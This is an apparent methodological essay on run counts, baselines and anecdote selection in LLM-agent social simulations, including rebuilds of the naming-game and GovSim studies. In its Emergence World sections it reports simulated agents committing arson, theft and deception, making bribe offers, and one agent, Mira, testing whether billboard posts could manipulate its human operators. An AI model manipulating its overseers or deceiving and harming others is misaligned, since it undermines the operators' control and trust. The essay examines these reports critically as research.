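In Greenfield, Zheng and colleagues found that agents that talked shifted 0.23 points more than agents that wrote alone (p = 0.14). The published run averages have a standard deviation of about 0.24 within each condition, so detecting a true difference of 0.23 would take about 18 runs per condition. The experiment had eight runs with conversation and five with solitary writing, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

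Very small pilots tend to underestimate the variation between runs. In an agent-based simulation described in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), the estimated variation kept rising up to the fourth run and settled from the fifth. Five runs were enough to estimate the variation in that simulation, but testing a claim may take many more. Researchers should fix the final number of runs before looking at the main results, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant inflates false positives, as simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed.

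The final report should give the result of every run as well as the average. If all ten residents survive in five runs and none survive in the other five, the average is five survivors, which no run produced. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, makes the similar point that a study has to describe the variation between runs.

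### One world, run ten times

Alisch and colleagues ran their world of 50 agents ten times, with the same personas, empty memories, platforms and schedules each time. They used one fixed version of Qwen3.5-122B on their own servers, because a company can update a commercial model between runs without notice. They didn't fix random seeds, so the runs differed only because of the model's random word choices and the resulting timing of the agents' turns.

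In every world, agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few. Alisch and colleagues call two agents a sustained dyad, or lasting pair, if they were in contact in each of at least seven consecutive hours. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 agents, an average of 81 per world became lasting pairs. The question is whether the same lasting pairs formed in different worlds more often than chance would predict.

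The answer depends on what "chance" means. The simpler baseline gives every pair the same 6.6% probability of lasting in each world. The expected number of pairs that last in at least *k* of the ten worlds is then

1,225 × P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* is binomial with 10 trials and probability 0.066

But some agents are more sociable than others, and two agents with many partners will often end up together even if they have no preference for each other. The stricter baseline allows for this by keeping each agent's number of lasting partners in each world and shuffling who those partners are. The shuffle repeatedly swaps the ends of two links, as Ye and colleagues did to rewire their social network. Alisch and colleagues shuffled each world 400 times.

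| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected given each agent's sociability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 world | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Fifty-six pairs recurred in at least three worlds, which is close to the 53.3 expected from sociability alone but well above the simpler baseline of 29.5. There is a real excess at four or more worlds, with 23 pairs compared with an expected 12.2 (p < 0.0025). The simpler baseline would have made this excess look more than three times as large.

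Researchers can also learn little about particular relationships from a single run. The ten worlds produced 806 lasting pairs, counting a pair once for each world in which it lasted. Of these, 370 (46%) lasted in only one world. A researcher who had run one world and described a lasting friendship from it would have had nearly an even chance of picking one that formed in none of the other nine.

General features of the society were much more repeatable. Alisch and colleagues classed 32 of 37 parameters as stable, including several measures of the contact network and the rates at which pairs started and stopped talking. Their criterion is lenient. A parameter counts as stable if its average is at least 1.4 times its standard deviation across the worlds, which allows a standard deviation of up to about 71% of the average. But among the 31 parameters they plotted, the median standard deviation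 was only 17% of the average, and none exceeded 50%.

The five parameters that failed had averages close to zero, and most of them measured whether agents preferred partners like themselves. The criterion compares a parameter's variation with its average, so it can't class these parameters as stable even if they are reliably near zero. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that they are unpredictable.

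### Where the findings stopped

The excess of recurring pairs appeared only in the original combination of personas and model. Alisch and colleagues ran five worlds with each of three other sets of personas and found no excess over the stricter baseline. Five worlds were probably too few to detect one, since the excess was usually undetectable when they drew random sets of five from the original ten worlds. In those draws, an average of 11.4 pairs recurred in at least three worlds, compared with 7.3 expected. But the other persona sets fell below their baselines, which suggests that their recurrence was weaker or absent.

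Ten worlds run with another model, Llama 4 Scout, gave a clearer negative result. No pair lasted in four or more of them, while sociability predicted 1.9 such pairs. An excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none.

In the original worlds, pairs that expressed similar and unusually pronounced emotions when they first met became lasting pairs at 1.29 times the usual rate. The ratio was 1.39 in the first Llama 4 Scout world but averaged 1.04 across all ten, so the nine later worlds averaged about 1.00. If Alisch and colleagues had stopped after the first world, they would have reported that the finding carried over to another model.

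### Stable is not the same as robust

A result is stable if it recurs when researchers rerun the same configuration, and robust if it survives reasonable changes to that configuration. More runs of one configuration can show only whether a result is stable. Another thousand runs of the prose persona would have given Ye and colleagues a more precise cooperation rate for GPT-5.2, but would not have shown that writing the persona in bullet points lowered the rate from 98% to 23%.

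The arithmetic is much like that of agents within a run. Suppose a researcher tries *C* wordings, runs each *n* times and averages the results. If σ² is the variance between runs with the same wording and τ² is the variance between wordings, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/*C* + σ²/(*Cn*)

Let τ² be the variance between wordings and σ² the variance between runs of the same wording. If a study uses only one wording, more runs reduce the contribution of σ² to the variance of the estimate but not that of τ². If both are 1, thirty runs of one wording give a variance of 1.03, while three runs of each of ten wordings give 0.13. This assumes that the ten wordings fairly represent the reasonable ones.

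The right unit of analysis depends on how broad the claim is. It is the run for a claim about one configuration, but closer to the model for a claim about language models in general. A study that runs two models ten times each therefore has a sample size of two for the general claim.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The money and computing needed for additional runs vary greatly between studies. Amar's pilot cost less than a dollar in model fees, so ten times as many seeds would have cost less than ten dollars. Zheng and colleagues' 56 main runs used about 90 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Alisch and colleagues needed 32 such processors for their ten worlds.

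A team with a fixed budget can spend it on more runs, more agents or longer runs. If cost is proportional to the number of agents, the formula for effective sample size gives a direct comparison. The table shows 200 agents divided among different numbers of runs.

| Design | Effective *n* if *r* = 0.05 | Effective *n* if *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 runs of 100 agents | 34 | 4 |
| 8 runs of 25 agents | 91 | 15 |
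| 20 runs of 10 agents | 138 | 36 |

More runs are the better choice at either correlation, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same advice for trials with classes or hospital departments. Two runs are an even worse choice than the table suggests, because they provide almost no information about how much results vary between runs. Small worlds have an even greater advantage if every agent talks to every other, because the number of conversations then grows roughly with the square of the population.

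However, a town of ten may behave differently from a town of 100, and *r* may change with the size of the group. If a claim concerns large populations, researchers have to simulate some. *Eco3S* (2026), which presents a system for simulating economies and societies, tried populations from 100 to 10,000 and chose 2,000 for its historical simulations as a compromise between stable aggregate results and cost. Researchers can also combine group sizes in one study, which can show whether the outcome depends on size. For example, *The marginal majority effect* describes a human experiment on social influence that used 10 to 15 worlds of 100 people and 20 to 30 worlds of 15 for each question.

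A longer run is worthwhile if the outcome takes time to develop. By definition, Alisch and colleagues could not have observed a lasting pair in less than seven hours. But ten days of one run can't replace ten runs, because each day starts from the memories and relationships of the day before. Extra time also doesn't reliably erase the effects of early accidents. In the original Music Lab data, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of 15 of 16 worlds, but in Hashemi and colleagues' worlds with sorted titles, the average change was close to zero.

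Researchers can save money by copying a simulated world partway through and continuing it several times, as Alisch and colleagues did when they swapped agents' memories. The continuations show how much later events depend on chance. But they share the same early history, so they count as one run for a claim about the whole process.

A team that has the budget for only one large run can first repeat a smaller, shorter version 10 or 20 times. This would give a rough idea of which outcomes vary most, though the variation might be different at full size. The team could then present the large run as a case study of what can happen, and say which of its outcomes were consistent across the small runs.

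## Choosing which episodes to report

Researchers who present a large run as a case study must still choose which episodes to describe. The five towns of Emergence World produced 70,489 logged actions, and the mixed town's log alone could supply several different stories. In one, two agents named Flora and Mira set fire to the town's buildings. In another, an agent named Lovely publishes a statistical analysis of its neighbors' aggression, registers four predictions, and builds a brick monument to the dead.

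A third story concerns Lux, a new resident whom the survivors voted to create. Two of them published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. In one part of their paper, Akkil and colleagues describe these preparations as serious deliberation about renewing the population. In another, they count a claim about Lux as verified misinformation because no such agent existed. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they would give readers different impressions of the town.

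Anecdote selection means reporting striking episodes without saying how many runs and logs the researchers searched to find them. It can mislead readers even when every reported detail is true, because readers cannot tell from an episode how many others the researchers could have reported.

### Why remarkable episodes are common

Suppose that 50 kinds of episode would strike a researcher as remarkable, such as an agent founding a religion or voting for its own removal, and that each has an independent 2% chance of happening in any run. The chance that a run contains none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance that it contains at least one is 64%. Across three runs, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%, and across five runs it is over 99%.

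In this example, any particular episode occurs in only one run out of 50, but a researcher who reads a whole log will usually find something equally rare.

These numbers are invented, and real episodes are not independent. A town that descends into chaos may produce several in one run, which would leave more of the other runs with none. But 50 kinds may also be too few, because nobody writes the list in advance and a researcher can recognize an episode as remarkable without having imagined it beforehand. With 200 kinds, 98% of single runs would contain at least one.

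Selection also invalidates the usual confidence intervals, which assume that the researcher chose the outcome before the run. In the example, every kind of episode has a true rate of 2%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for an outcome seen in one run out of one starts at 2.5%, so it excludes the true rate whichever episode the researcher picks.

### The party in Smallville

The Valentine's Day party is the best-known episode in this literature, and Park and colleagues documented it well. They had planted news of the party with one agent, Isabella, so they did not have to search a log for the episode. After two game days, they asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party. Thirteen did, including Isabella. For each of the other twelve, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news.

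Five of the twelve invited agents came. Park and colleagues interviewed the seven that stayed away. Three cited other commitments, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest but had not planned to come.

The researchers also tracked news of Sam's candidacy for mayor. Like news of the party, it started with one agent, but it spread less widely, reaching only eight by the end. The researchers reported outright failures too, including agents that entered shops after closing time and walked into an occupied one-person bathroom.

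All of this comes from a single run, and another might have ended with twenty guests or an empty cafe.

Readers of the paper's abstract alone would also give the agents too much credit for the romance. The abstract describes agents asking each other out on "dates" after researchers supplied only the idea of the party. The body of the paper describes one date, between Maria and Klaus, and the researchers had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her persona.

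### The same party on a laptop

It is hard to judge whether 13 and 5 are impressive without knowing what a much simpler process would produce. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) provides a comparison by replacing Smallville's agents with two rules, fitted to decisions the language model DeepSeek made about passing on an invitation and attending. The first rule gives the probability that an agent tells an acquaintance, which rises with the strength of their relationship. The second gives the probability that an invited agent attends. Itkin then let the invitation spread through a network of 25 agents for two simulated days.

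With about six acquaintances per agent, 11.4 agents in the model hear about the party and 4.5 attend, compared with the published 13 and 5. The model has no reflections or daily plans, so simple word of mouth could produce counts close to the published ones. Those counts are therefore little evidence that Smallville's elaborate memory system was necessary. The model does not cover the decorating or the date.

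However, the match depends on the assumed network. The invitation reaches about 7 agents if each has four acquaintances, about 19 if each has ten, and all 25 if everyone can talk to everyone. Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network and calls the reproduction "semi-quantitative".

Park and colleagues' published figures allow a rough check. Network density, the share of all possible pairs of agents who know of each other, rose from 0.167 at the start to 0.74 by the end. Each agent therefore had an average of 0.167 × 24 = 4 acquaintances at the start and about 18 by the end. Itkin's model would predict only about 7 agents hearing of the party with the starting network, roughly half the published 13, and probably far more than 13 with the final network.

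Six acquaintances is plausible, but so are many other values between these extremes. A value slightly above four would have matched the eight agents who heard about Sam's candidacy. The model is more useful as a baseline than as a confirmation of the published counts. A team could run a similar model thousands of times with very little computing to see how often news of a party spreads this far, or fails to spread at all, before deciding that the result needs a special explanation.

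### Mira's vote

The most widely repeated episode from Emergence World comes from the company's May 2026 post about the study. Akkil and colleagues write that after governance and relationships had broken down, the agent Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". They call the episode "a milestone for multi-agent research".

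The post doesn't name the town. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese article about the experiment, places the vote in the mixed town. This fits the published results, since seven agents died there, while all ten survived in the Gemini-only town.

The result of the vote could be called a suicide, or an expulsion that Mira supported. Removing a resident takes 70% approval, so Mira's vote could be decisive only if most of the others had also voted for removal. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, which cites The Guardian, other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" because they were concerned about the pair's behavior. Mira might also have been inclined to vote for most proposals, in which case this vote would need no special explanation.

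The prompts also encouraged parts of the story. Mira and Flora became romantic partners, but every agent's prompt contained the instruction "USE PHYSICAL INTERACTIONS: hug, kiss, flirt." Kissing and flirting also restored Influence, one of the agents' needs. The post describes Mira testing whether billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, as an example of awareness that the company "did not explicitly program". But Mira's role description included instructions to run social experiments, spread strategic information and learn to engineer agents' behavior, so extending this to humans is a smaller step than the post suggests.

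Every town had the same ten characters, so there were five Miras. In the Gemini-only town, Mira had the same role and model as in the mixed town and survived all 15 days. The Claude town's Mira also survived. In the Grok town, Mira broadcast that it was dying and needed a credit, although it held about 15. The removal vote is therefore not good evidence of a stable trait of the character or the model.

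### From the company's post to the press

Other writers changed basic facts when they retold the episode. A Substack newsletter on AI governance placed it in the Gemini town, where nobody died. *AI agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds* (Cortright, 2026) quotes the Guardian as writing that the agents "deleted themselves", although the company's post describes only Mira's removal. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog printed the diary line in quotation marks as "the only remaining act of autonomy preserving integrity", perhaps after translating it into another language and back.

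Writers also added motives to the company's post, which gives a sequence of events followed by a vote and a diary entry. In ThePrint's version, Mira "was sad" and decided to commit suicide. The newsletter calls the vote an act of remorse, while Huxiu compares it to Albert Camus's questions about the meaning of existence. The diary entry doesn't support any one of these readings over the others.

Some accounts also presented the findings as broader or more causal than they were. Cortright's piece has "inevitably" in its title but links to a post describing a town with no crimes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September 2026, repeats the researchers' explanation that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The study did not vary how much time agents had, and agents in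 the Grok town threw the first punches within hours.

The story also appears in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, as OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), whose summary is marked as AI-generated. Six months after the company's post, Yetman (2026) retold the study in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* and described the towns as closed environments, although the agents had live news and internet access.

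The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) leaves Mira out but still has a selection problem. It concentrates on crime and survival and gets most of the main numbers right. However, it describes the study as five simulations and doesn't mention that the company had run each configuration several times and was showing one run of each, so readers could not know that there were other results to ask about.

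All the articles about Mira's vote rely on the same event in the same run. Their number shows how readily people repeat the story, but adds no evidence about how often agents do such things.

### One "representative" run

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", that the broad outcomes were consistent, and that their figures show "one representative run per world". They do not report how many runs they did, how they chose the representative ones, or what happened in the others, and they released logs only for the representative runs. Their paper also does not mention Mira's vote, the study's best-known episode, which appears only in the company's post.

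"Representative" could mean that a run had the median crime total, that it had the usual number of survivors, or that the researchers thought it illustrated the town well. Readers could check the first two if the company published a short table of results. Selecting a run for the third reason would be much closer to choosing a favorite.

A run with typical totals can contain very untypical episodes. In the invented example, 64% of runs have a one-in-fifty episode, and a run with an average crime count can be one of them. The label therefore can't show that Mira's vote was typical, whatever the selection rule was.

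The unpublished runs could also strengthen the finding. If Mira voted for its own removal in every run of the mixed town, that would be far more interesting than a single case. The company presumably has the logs to check.

### What one episode can establish

A verified episode shows that something can happen under the conditions of that run, which is enough to refute a claim that it never happens. For example, the Claude agent Kade stole from Flora in the mixed town, which disproves the idea that agents running on this model never steal.

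The possibility of a harmful outcome can matter a great deal. If a company runs 1,000 groups of agents and 2% of them destroy something important, the company has 20 incidents. But to plan for this, it needs to know whether the rate is 2% or one in a million, and it can't learn that from a single striking case.

An episode that occurs in one town but not in another is also weaker evidence of a difference between the towns than it seems. Kade's three offenses in the mixed town came in one burst, among 4,122 actions. In the Claude town, Kade committed none in 1,826 actions. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a model that is peaceful among cooperative agents "will produce retaliatory violations" among agents with different norms. But if Kade was equally likely to have such a burst in either town, at a rate of one per 4,122 actions, the expected number in the Claude town would be 1,826/4,122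 = 0.44, and the chance of seeing none would be about e^−0.44, or 64%.

Retaliation is still a reasonable explanation, because Kade acted only against Flora, who had burned down its home. The other nine Claude agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes. But one episode is weak evidence that the change of neighbors caused the difference in behavior. Readers can work this out only because Akkil and colleagues published the number of actions along with the story.

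A single episode also cannot show what caused it. Mira's relationship with Flora broke down before the vote, but thousands of other events also came before it. To test whether the breakdown mattered, researchers could first save the town just before the vote and continue it 20 times. If Mira voted for removal in 19 continuations, its situation at that moment made the vote very likely. If it did so in only one, chance played a large part. Researchers could then change one thing, such as restoring the relationship or deleting Mira's recent diary entries, and repeat the continuations to see whether the proportion changed.

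The diary is poor evidence of Mira's motive, because the same model produced both the vote and the explanation. In continuations where Mira voted against removal, the model might write an equally eloquent entry about the importance of staying. Comparing diary entries from continuations with opposite votes would show whether the stated reasons differ before the vote or appear only afterward.

### How to report an episode

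A good report of an episode describes both the event and how researchers found it. The table applies six reporting rules to the two cases.

| What to report | Smallville's party | Mira's vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs searched | One run of two game days | "Several" per configuration; no number or selection rule |
| Search method | Planted the news, then interviewed every agent | Not described |
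| Rate | 13 of 25 knew; 5 of 12 invited agents came | None given |
| Counterexamples | Interviews with the seven who stayed away | Two other Miras survived, but the post does not discuss them |
| Logs | Public code and a replay of a simulation | Released for the representative runs only |
| Blind coding | Answers checked against memories; no blind coders described | None described |

The rate needs a denominator that fits the episode. For Mira's vote, a sensible one is the number of times an agent could vote on its own removal. Akkil and colleagues released the raw votes and proposals for the representative runs, so anyone could count these chances and how often the agent voted yes. Suppose five agents, including Mira, faced removal. Mira's vote was not unusual if all five supported their own removal, but if the other four voted against it, an account of Mira's vote should include theirs.

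Elsewhere in the paper, the same team searched the log properly for deception. They had a language model classify every logged action, then checked each action it flagged as deceptive against the records of credits, votes and actions. Of the 28 flags in the mixed town, they confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not check 9. Some of the rejected flags were true accusations of theft that the classifier had mistaken for lies.

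They also searched for corruption. In the Grok town, they found about 25 offers to trade favors for votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, only two vote trades went through, and no bribes were completed. One of the trades involved no money, and in the other the recipient returned the payment. A writer could have made the Grok town look thoroughly corrupt by accurately quoting three or four of the offers.

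Akkil and colleagues disclose the gaps in their search, so readers can take them into account. Failed model calls left up to 200 actions unchecked in both the Claude and Grok towns, and the classifier received only the first 300 characters of an action's details. The counts of deception are therefore minimums.

In blind coding, the people who classify episodes do not know which model or condition each episode comes from, or what result the researchers hope for. The labels that Akkil and colleagues gave the five towns show why this is useful. Their written rubric defines collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the 15 days are over. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns all met that definition, but the researchers gave only the Grok town that label. They classed the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population,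 although all ten agents had died. The rubric allows categories to overlap, and the researchers chose the label they thought fit best. A coder with only the rubric and an anonymized log might have chosen differently.

After noticing a surprising episode, researchers can estimate how often it occurs by counting it in new runs and excluding the run where they first saw it. If it appears in one of ten new runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is 2% to 40%. This interval is wide, but the original selection of the episode doesn't bias it.

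An episode that never reappears was not necessarily a fluke or an error. An episode with a true rate of 2% has an 82% chance of being absent from ten runs, and researchers would need 114 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it again. When they can't do that many, they can publish a random sample of ordinary episodes next to the striking one. Ten randomly chosen hours from the mixed town would take little space and let readers see how much of life there resembled the story about Mira and Flora.

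## Rebuilding a published study to see if it holds

Researchers can rerun their own program to count how often it produces an episode, but the new runs use the same code, so they repeat any bug or odd setting in it. A second team that rebuilds the study can learn more, depending on which parts of the original it keeps.

| What the second team does | What it keeps | What a matching result supports | Why the result might differ |
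| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reruns the authors' code | Code, prompts, settings and, if possible, the model | The published result was not a fluke or a reporting mistake | Chance, a changed model or a faulty installation |
| Reimplements the study from the paper | The written description | The description is complete enough, and no bug in the original code caused the result | Any of the above, or a detail that the authors left out or the reader missed |
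| Tests the claim in a new design | Only the claim | The claim holds beyond one set-up | The claim is too broad, or the new design tests something else |

The five reproductions in the PIMMUR audit started from released code and then changed the prompts, so they combined a rerun with a new design.

### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether language-model agents can settle on a shared convention without anyone organizing it. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. Other researchers have since rebuilt the experiment and disputed what its results mean.

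The experiment is a version of the naming game, a standard way to study how a group comes to share a word. The main version has 24 agents. At each step, the program picks two at random, and each agent chooses a name from a list of letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt shows the choices and payoffs from its last five interactions. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a population, so agents have no incentive to seek agreement across the group.

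Populations running on each of four models came to share one name, even with ten letters to choose from. Flint Ashery and colleagues also make a more surprising claim, that groups favor particular names even when individual agents do not. To test this, they offered only two letters, Q and M. They recorded which letter agents chose with an empty memory, then ran 40 populations per model.

| Model | Agents choosing M on their first move | Populations settling on M |
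| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-move figures differs significantly from 50%. With Llama 3, agents chose Q very slightly more often at first, but every population settled on M, so their initial preference can't explain the result.

The evidence is weaker for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The choice of letters also matters, since when Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, 24 of 40 populations settled on F, which is also consistent with chance.

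Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to their memories. After one interaction, an agent nearly always repeats a name that matched and switches from one that did not, whichever letter it played. The difference between the letters appears after two mismatches. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chooses M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chooses Q only 45.1% of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the letters were interchangeable. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time on their third move. Other agents then encounter M more often, match on it more often and repeat it, until the whole population uses it.

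"Without individual bias" therefore means only that agents have no detectable bias on their first move. A single agent given those two histories already treats the letters differently. The difference appears when agents interact because interacting gives them such histories.

The researchers also ruled out several simpler explanations. They shuffled the order of the letters in every prompt, so agents could not favor whichever letter came first. In further tests with Llama 3, they replaced the letters with random strings that agents initially chose about equally often, and rewrote the prompt as a narrative and as bullet points. The populations still favored particular names. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning also showed a bias by its second move.

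Another experiment started with populations that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. With Llama 3, one such agent in a population of 48 was enough to overturn agreement on Q, while overturning agreement on M took six. With Claude, overturning agreement on either letter took five agents out of 24, which fits the weaker evidence that Claude populations prefer M.

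### Eight versions of one experiment

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the two-letter game to see how much the result depends on details that a reader could miss or interpret differently. Their baseline followed their best reading of the original paper's main text, and each of seven other versions changed one thing. They ran every version 20 times with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

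| Version | Runs settling on M | Average rounds until agents nearly always matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: the model observes the game, and a table shows the player's history | 7 of 20 | 16.1 |
| History as a narrative | 9 of 20 | 15.6 |
| History in JSON | 6 of 20 | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction first | 9 of 20 | 19.9 |
| Score for the whole game, not only remembered rounds | 7 of 20 | 14.9 |
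| Every agent paired once per round | 11 of 20 | 19.4 |
| Random choice after an unreadable answer, with no retry | 7 of 20 | 15.3 |
| The model plays the game itself | 20 of 20 | 5.3 |

In the first seven versions, between 30% and 55% of runs settled on M, and none of these results is distinguishable from a coin toss. In the last version, all 20 runs settled on M, and the agents reached agreement about three times as fast. The difference from the baseline is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.00001).

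The baseline prompt begins "You are observing a coordination game between two players" and asks the model to predict Player 1's next choice. The last version tells the model that it is playing and asks for its own choice. This contradicts the main text of the original paper, which describes the agent as an external observer. Downes and colleagues included this version to show what happens if someone misses that description. The mistake would be easy to make because it is natural to address a player as "you".

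The rebuild shows that this version of the experiment is highly sensitive to the agent's role, but it does not refute the original finding. The rebuild used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not in the original study. The original claim also depends on agents having no individual bias, but the baseline agents chose M 68% of the time with an empty memory.

The design would also probably have missed a moderate group bias. With 20 runs, at least 15 must settle on the same name for the result to differ significantly from a coin toss. If the true rate were 65%, as in the original Claude populations, the chance of 15 or more runs settling on M would be only about 25%.

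The baseline also differs from the original in ways that the eight versions do not test. The original main text describes the task as prediction, but in the published prompt the agents were asked which action Player 1 "should" play. Downes and colleagues asked which name Player 1 "will" choose. A recommendation and a forecast can differ, especially if the player has been making poor choices. The original agents also had to give their answer first and could generate only six tokens, which left no room to reason before choosing. The rebuild allowed 1,024 tokens, prompted the model to reason step by step, and used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

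Even so, the rebuild reveals a gap in the original checks. The original, narrative and bulleted prompts are all questions about what Player 1 should do, so none of them tests the model as the player. Researchers could test this by running the original code with both roles on the original Llama models, whose weights are public.

The rebuild also offers some weak support for the original claim. Across the seven observer versions, 56 of 140 runs (40%, 95% Wilson interval 32% to 48%) settled on M, so these groups may have leaned toward Q even though their members initially preferred M. This is only a reason to run a new experiment, because the result comes from combining versions after seeing their results, and all the versions used the same 20 seeds.

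Downes and colleagues also tested single agents on the pair of mirror-image histories. The answers leaned toward M in the baseline and toward Q when the model was the player, but the populations did the opposite in both cases. A researcher who measured only those two histories would have predicted the wrong winner.

The naming-game researchers tested their claim further in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). It reports that interaction can strengthen an individual bias, create a new one or override the model's preference, and that the effect of group size is nonlinear and differs between models. The follow-up extends the claim beyond one population size, but it comes from the same research group and uses a similar coordination game, so it provides less independent support than a study by a new team with a different task would.

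### Are the agents recalling published results?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that the conventions are spontaneous. Data leakage occurs when a model's training data includes material that researchers later use to test it. Decades of papers describe coordination games, so agents may converge because the model was trained on descriptions of players converging in such games. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the published results can't distinguish this from agents working out a convention themselves.

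The researchers gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted the outcome.

This test has the same limits as the recognition test in the PIMMUR audit. It shows that the models have the relevant knowledge, but not that they use it when choosing a letter.

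Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code contains a rule from the classic naming game. After a match, both players discard every name except the one that worked. If the program discards the other names for the agents, it is unsurprising that they use the remaining one again.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the rule as a standard part of the game. They point out that repeating a successful name does not guarantee agreement across a population, because different pairs may succeed with different names. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why M beats Q. These are good answers, but researchers could measure how much the rule matters by disabling it in the public code, checking whether the prompts change, and comparing the results.

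The reply presents several kinds of evidence against leakage. In one test, eight models were run five times each, and every answer described the game as having two players rather than a population. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model drawing on the naming-game literature would describe a population. But the prompt itself specifies two players, so the answers may only reflect that wording.

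They also argue that agents following a memorized solution would not abandon an established name when a committed minority appears. This rules out a script that fixes the group's final name, but the agents could still be following a simpler rule learned from the literature, such as repeating a choice after success and switching after failure. Agents following that rule would also change names if they met enough committed opponents.

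The strongest evidence that the models were not recalling published results is the name they settled on. Published research on coordination may make a model more likely to reach agreement, but it gives no reason for the agreed name to be M rather than Q. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established agreement on Q and moved to M without any committed agents. The models' training must still have shaped how they respond to different letters, but that is different from recalling an experiment's result.

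The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different findings. Learned knowledge of coordination games could explain much of the convergence, but it less easily explains the preference for a particular name. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

Leakage matters less for a claim about AI agents than for one about people, because a study of AI agents is partly a study of their training. The original paper says its agents are not stand-ins for human participants, although it also compares the results with human experiments. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge a similar problem with people, citing research in which economics students were more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts.

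A useful next test would change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, for example by giving agents points for choosing different names and deducting points for matching. If they still converged, that would suggest they were following a remembered pattern. If they learned to avoid matching, they would at least be responding to the stated payoffs, though they might know that game from training too.

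### GovSim, rerun and redesigned

The simulation platform GovSim is one of the few in this field that several teams have retested. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced it to study whether agents can share a resource without exhausting it. In the fishing scenario, five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, fishing ends for good.

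When the lake is full, the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If five agents each catch 10 tons a month, they can fish for the full 12 months and finish with 120 tons each.

The original paper reports that only the most powerful models ever managed the resource sustainably, and that even the best survived in fewer than 54% of cases. It also reports that agents did better when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone did the same, a moral principle called universalization.

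*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishing scenario from the released code, with eight of the original models and three runs per setup. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lasted all 12 months, while the other six models collapsed within two. Every model passed or failed as it had in the original study. Three runs were enough to confirm such a large difference, but the rerun did not test the 54% figure because it left out GovSim's two other scenarios.

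Agents in the rerun catch fish before their first conversation, so they never talked in any run that collapsed in the first month. GPT-4o mini, a model that Curvo and colleagues added, is an extreme case. Each of the five copies caught 20 tons at once, which emptied the lake, so the result provides no evidence about how those agents would negotiate.

Curvo and colleagues then changed the scenario so that agents had to remove trash from a shared house before it became unlivable. They describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishing scenario, but of the 11 models they tested in both, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every trash run. They reproduced the original result when they reran the code, but the trash scenario did not support the broader claim that only the largest models can cooperate.

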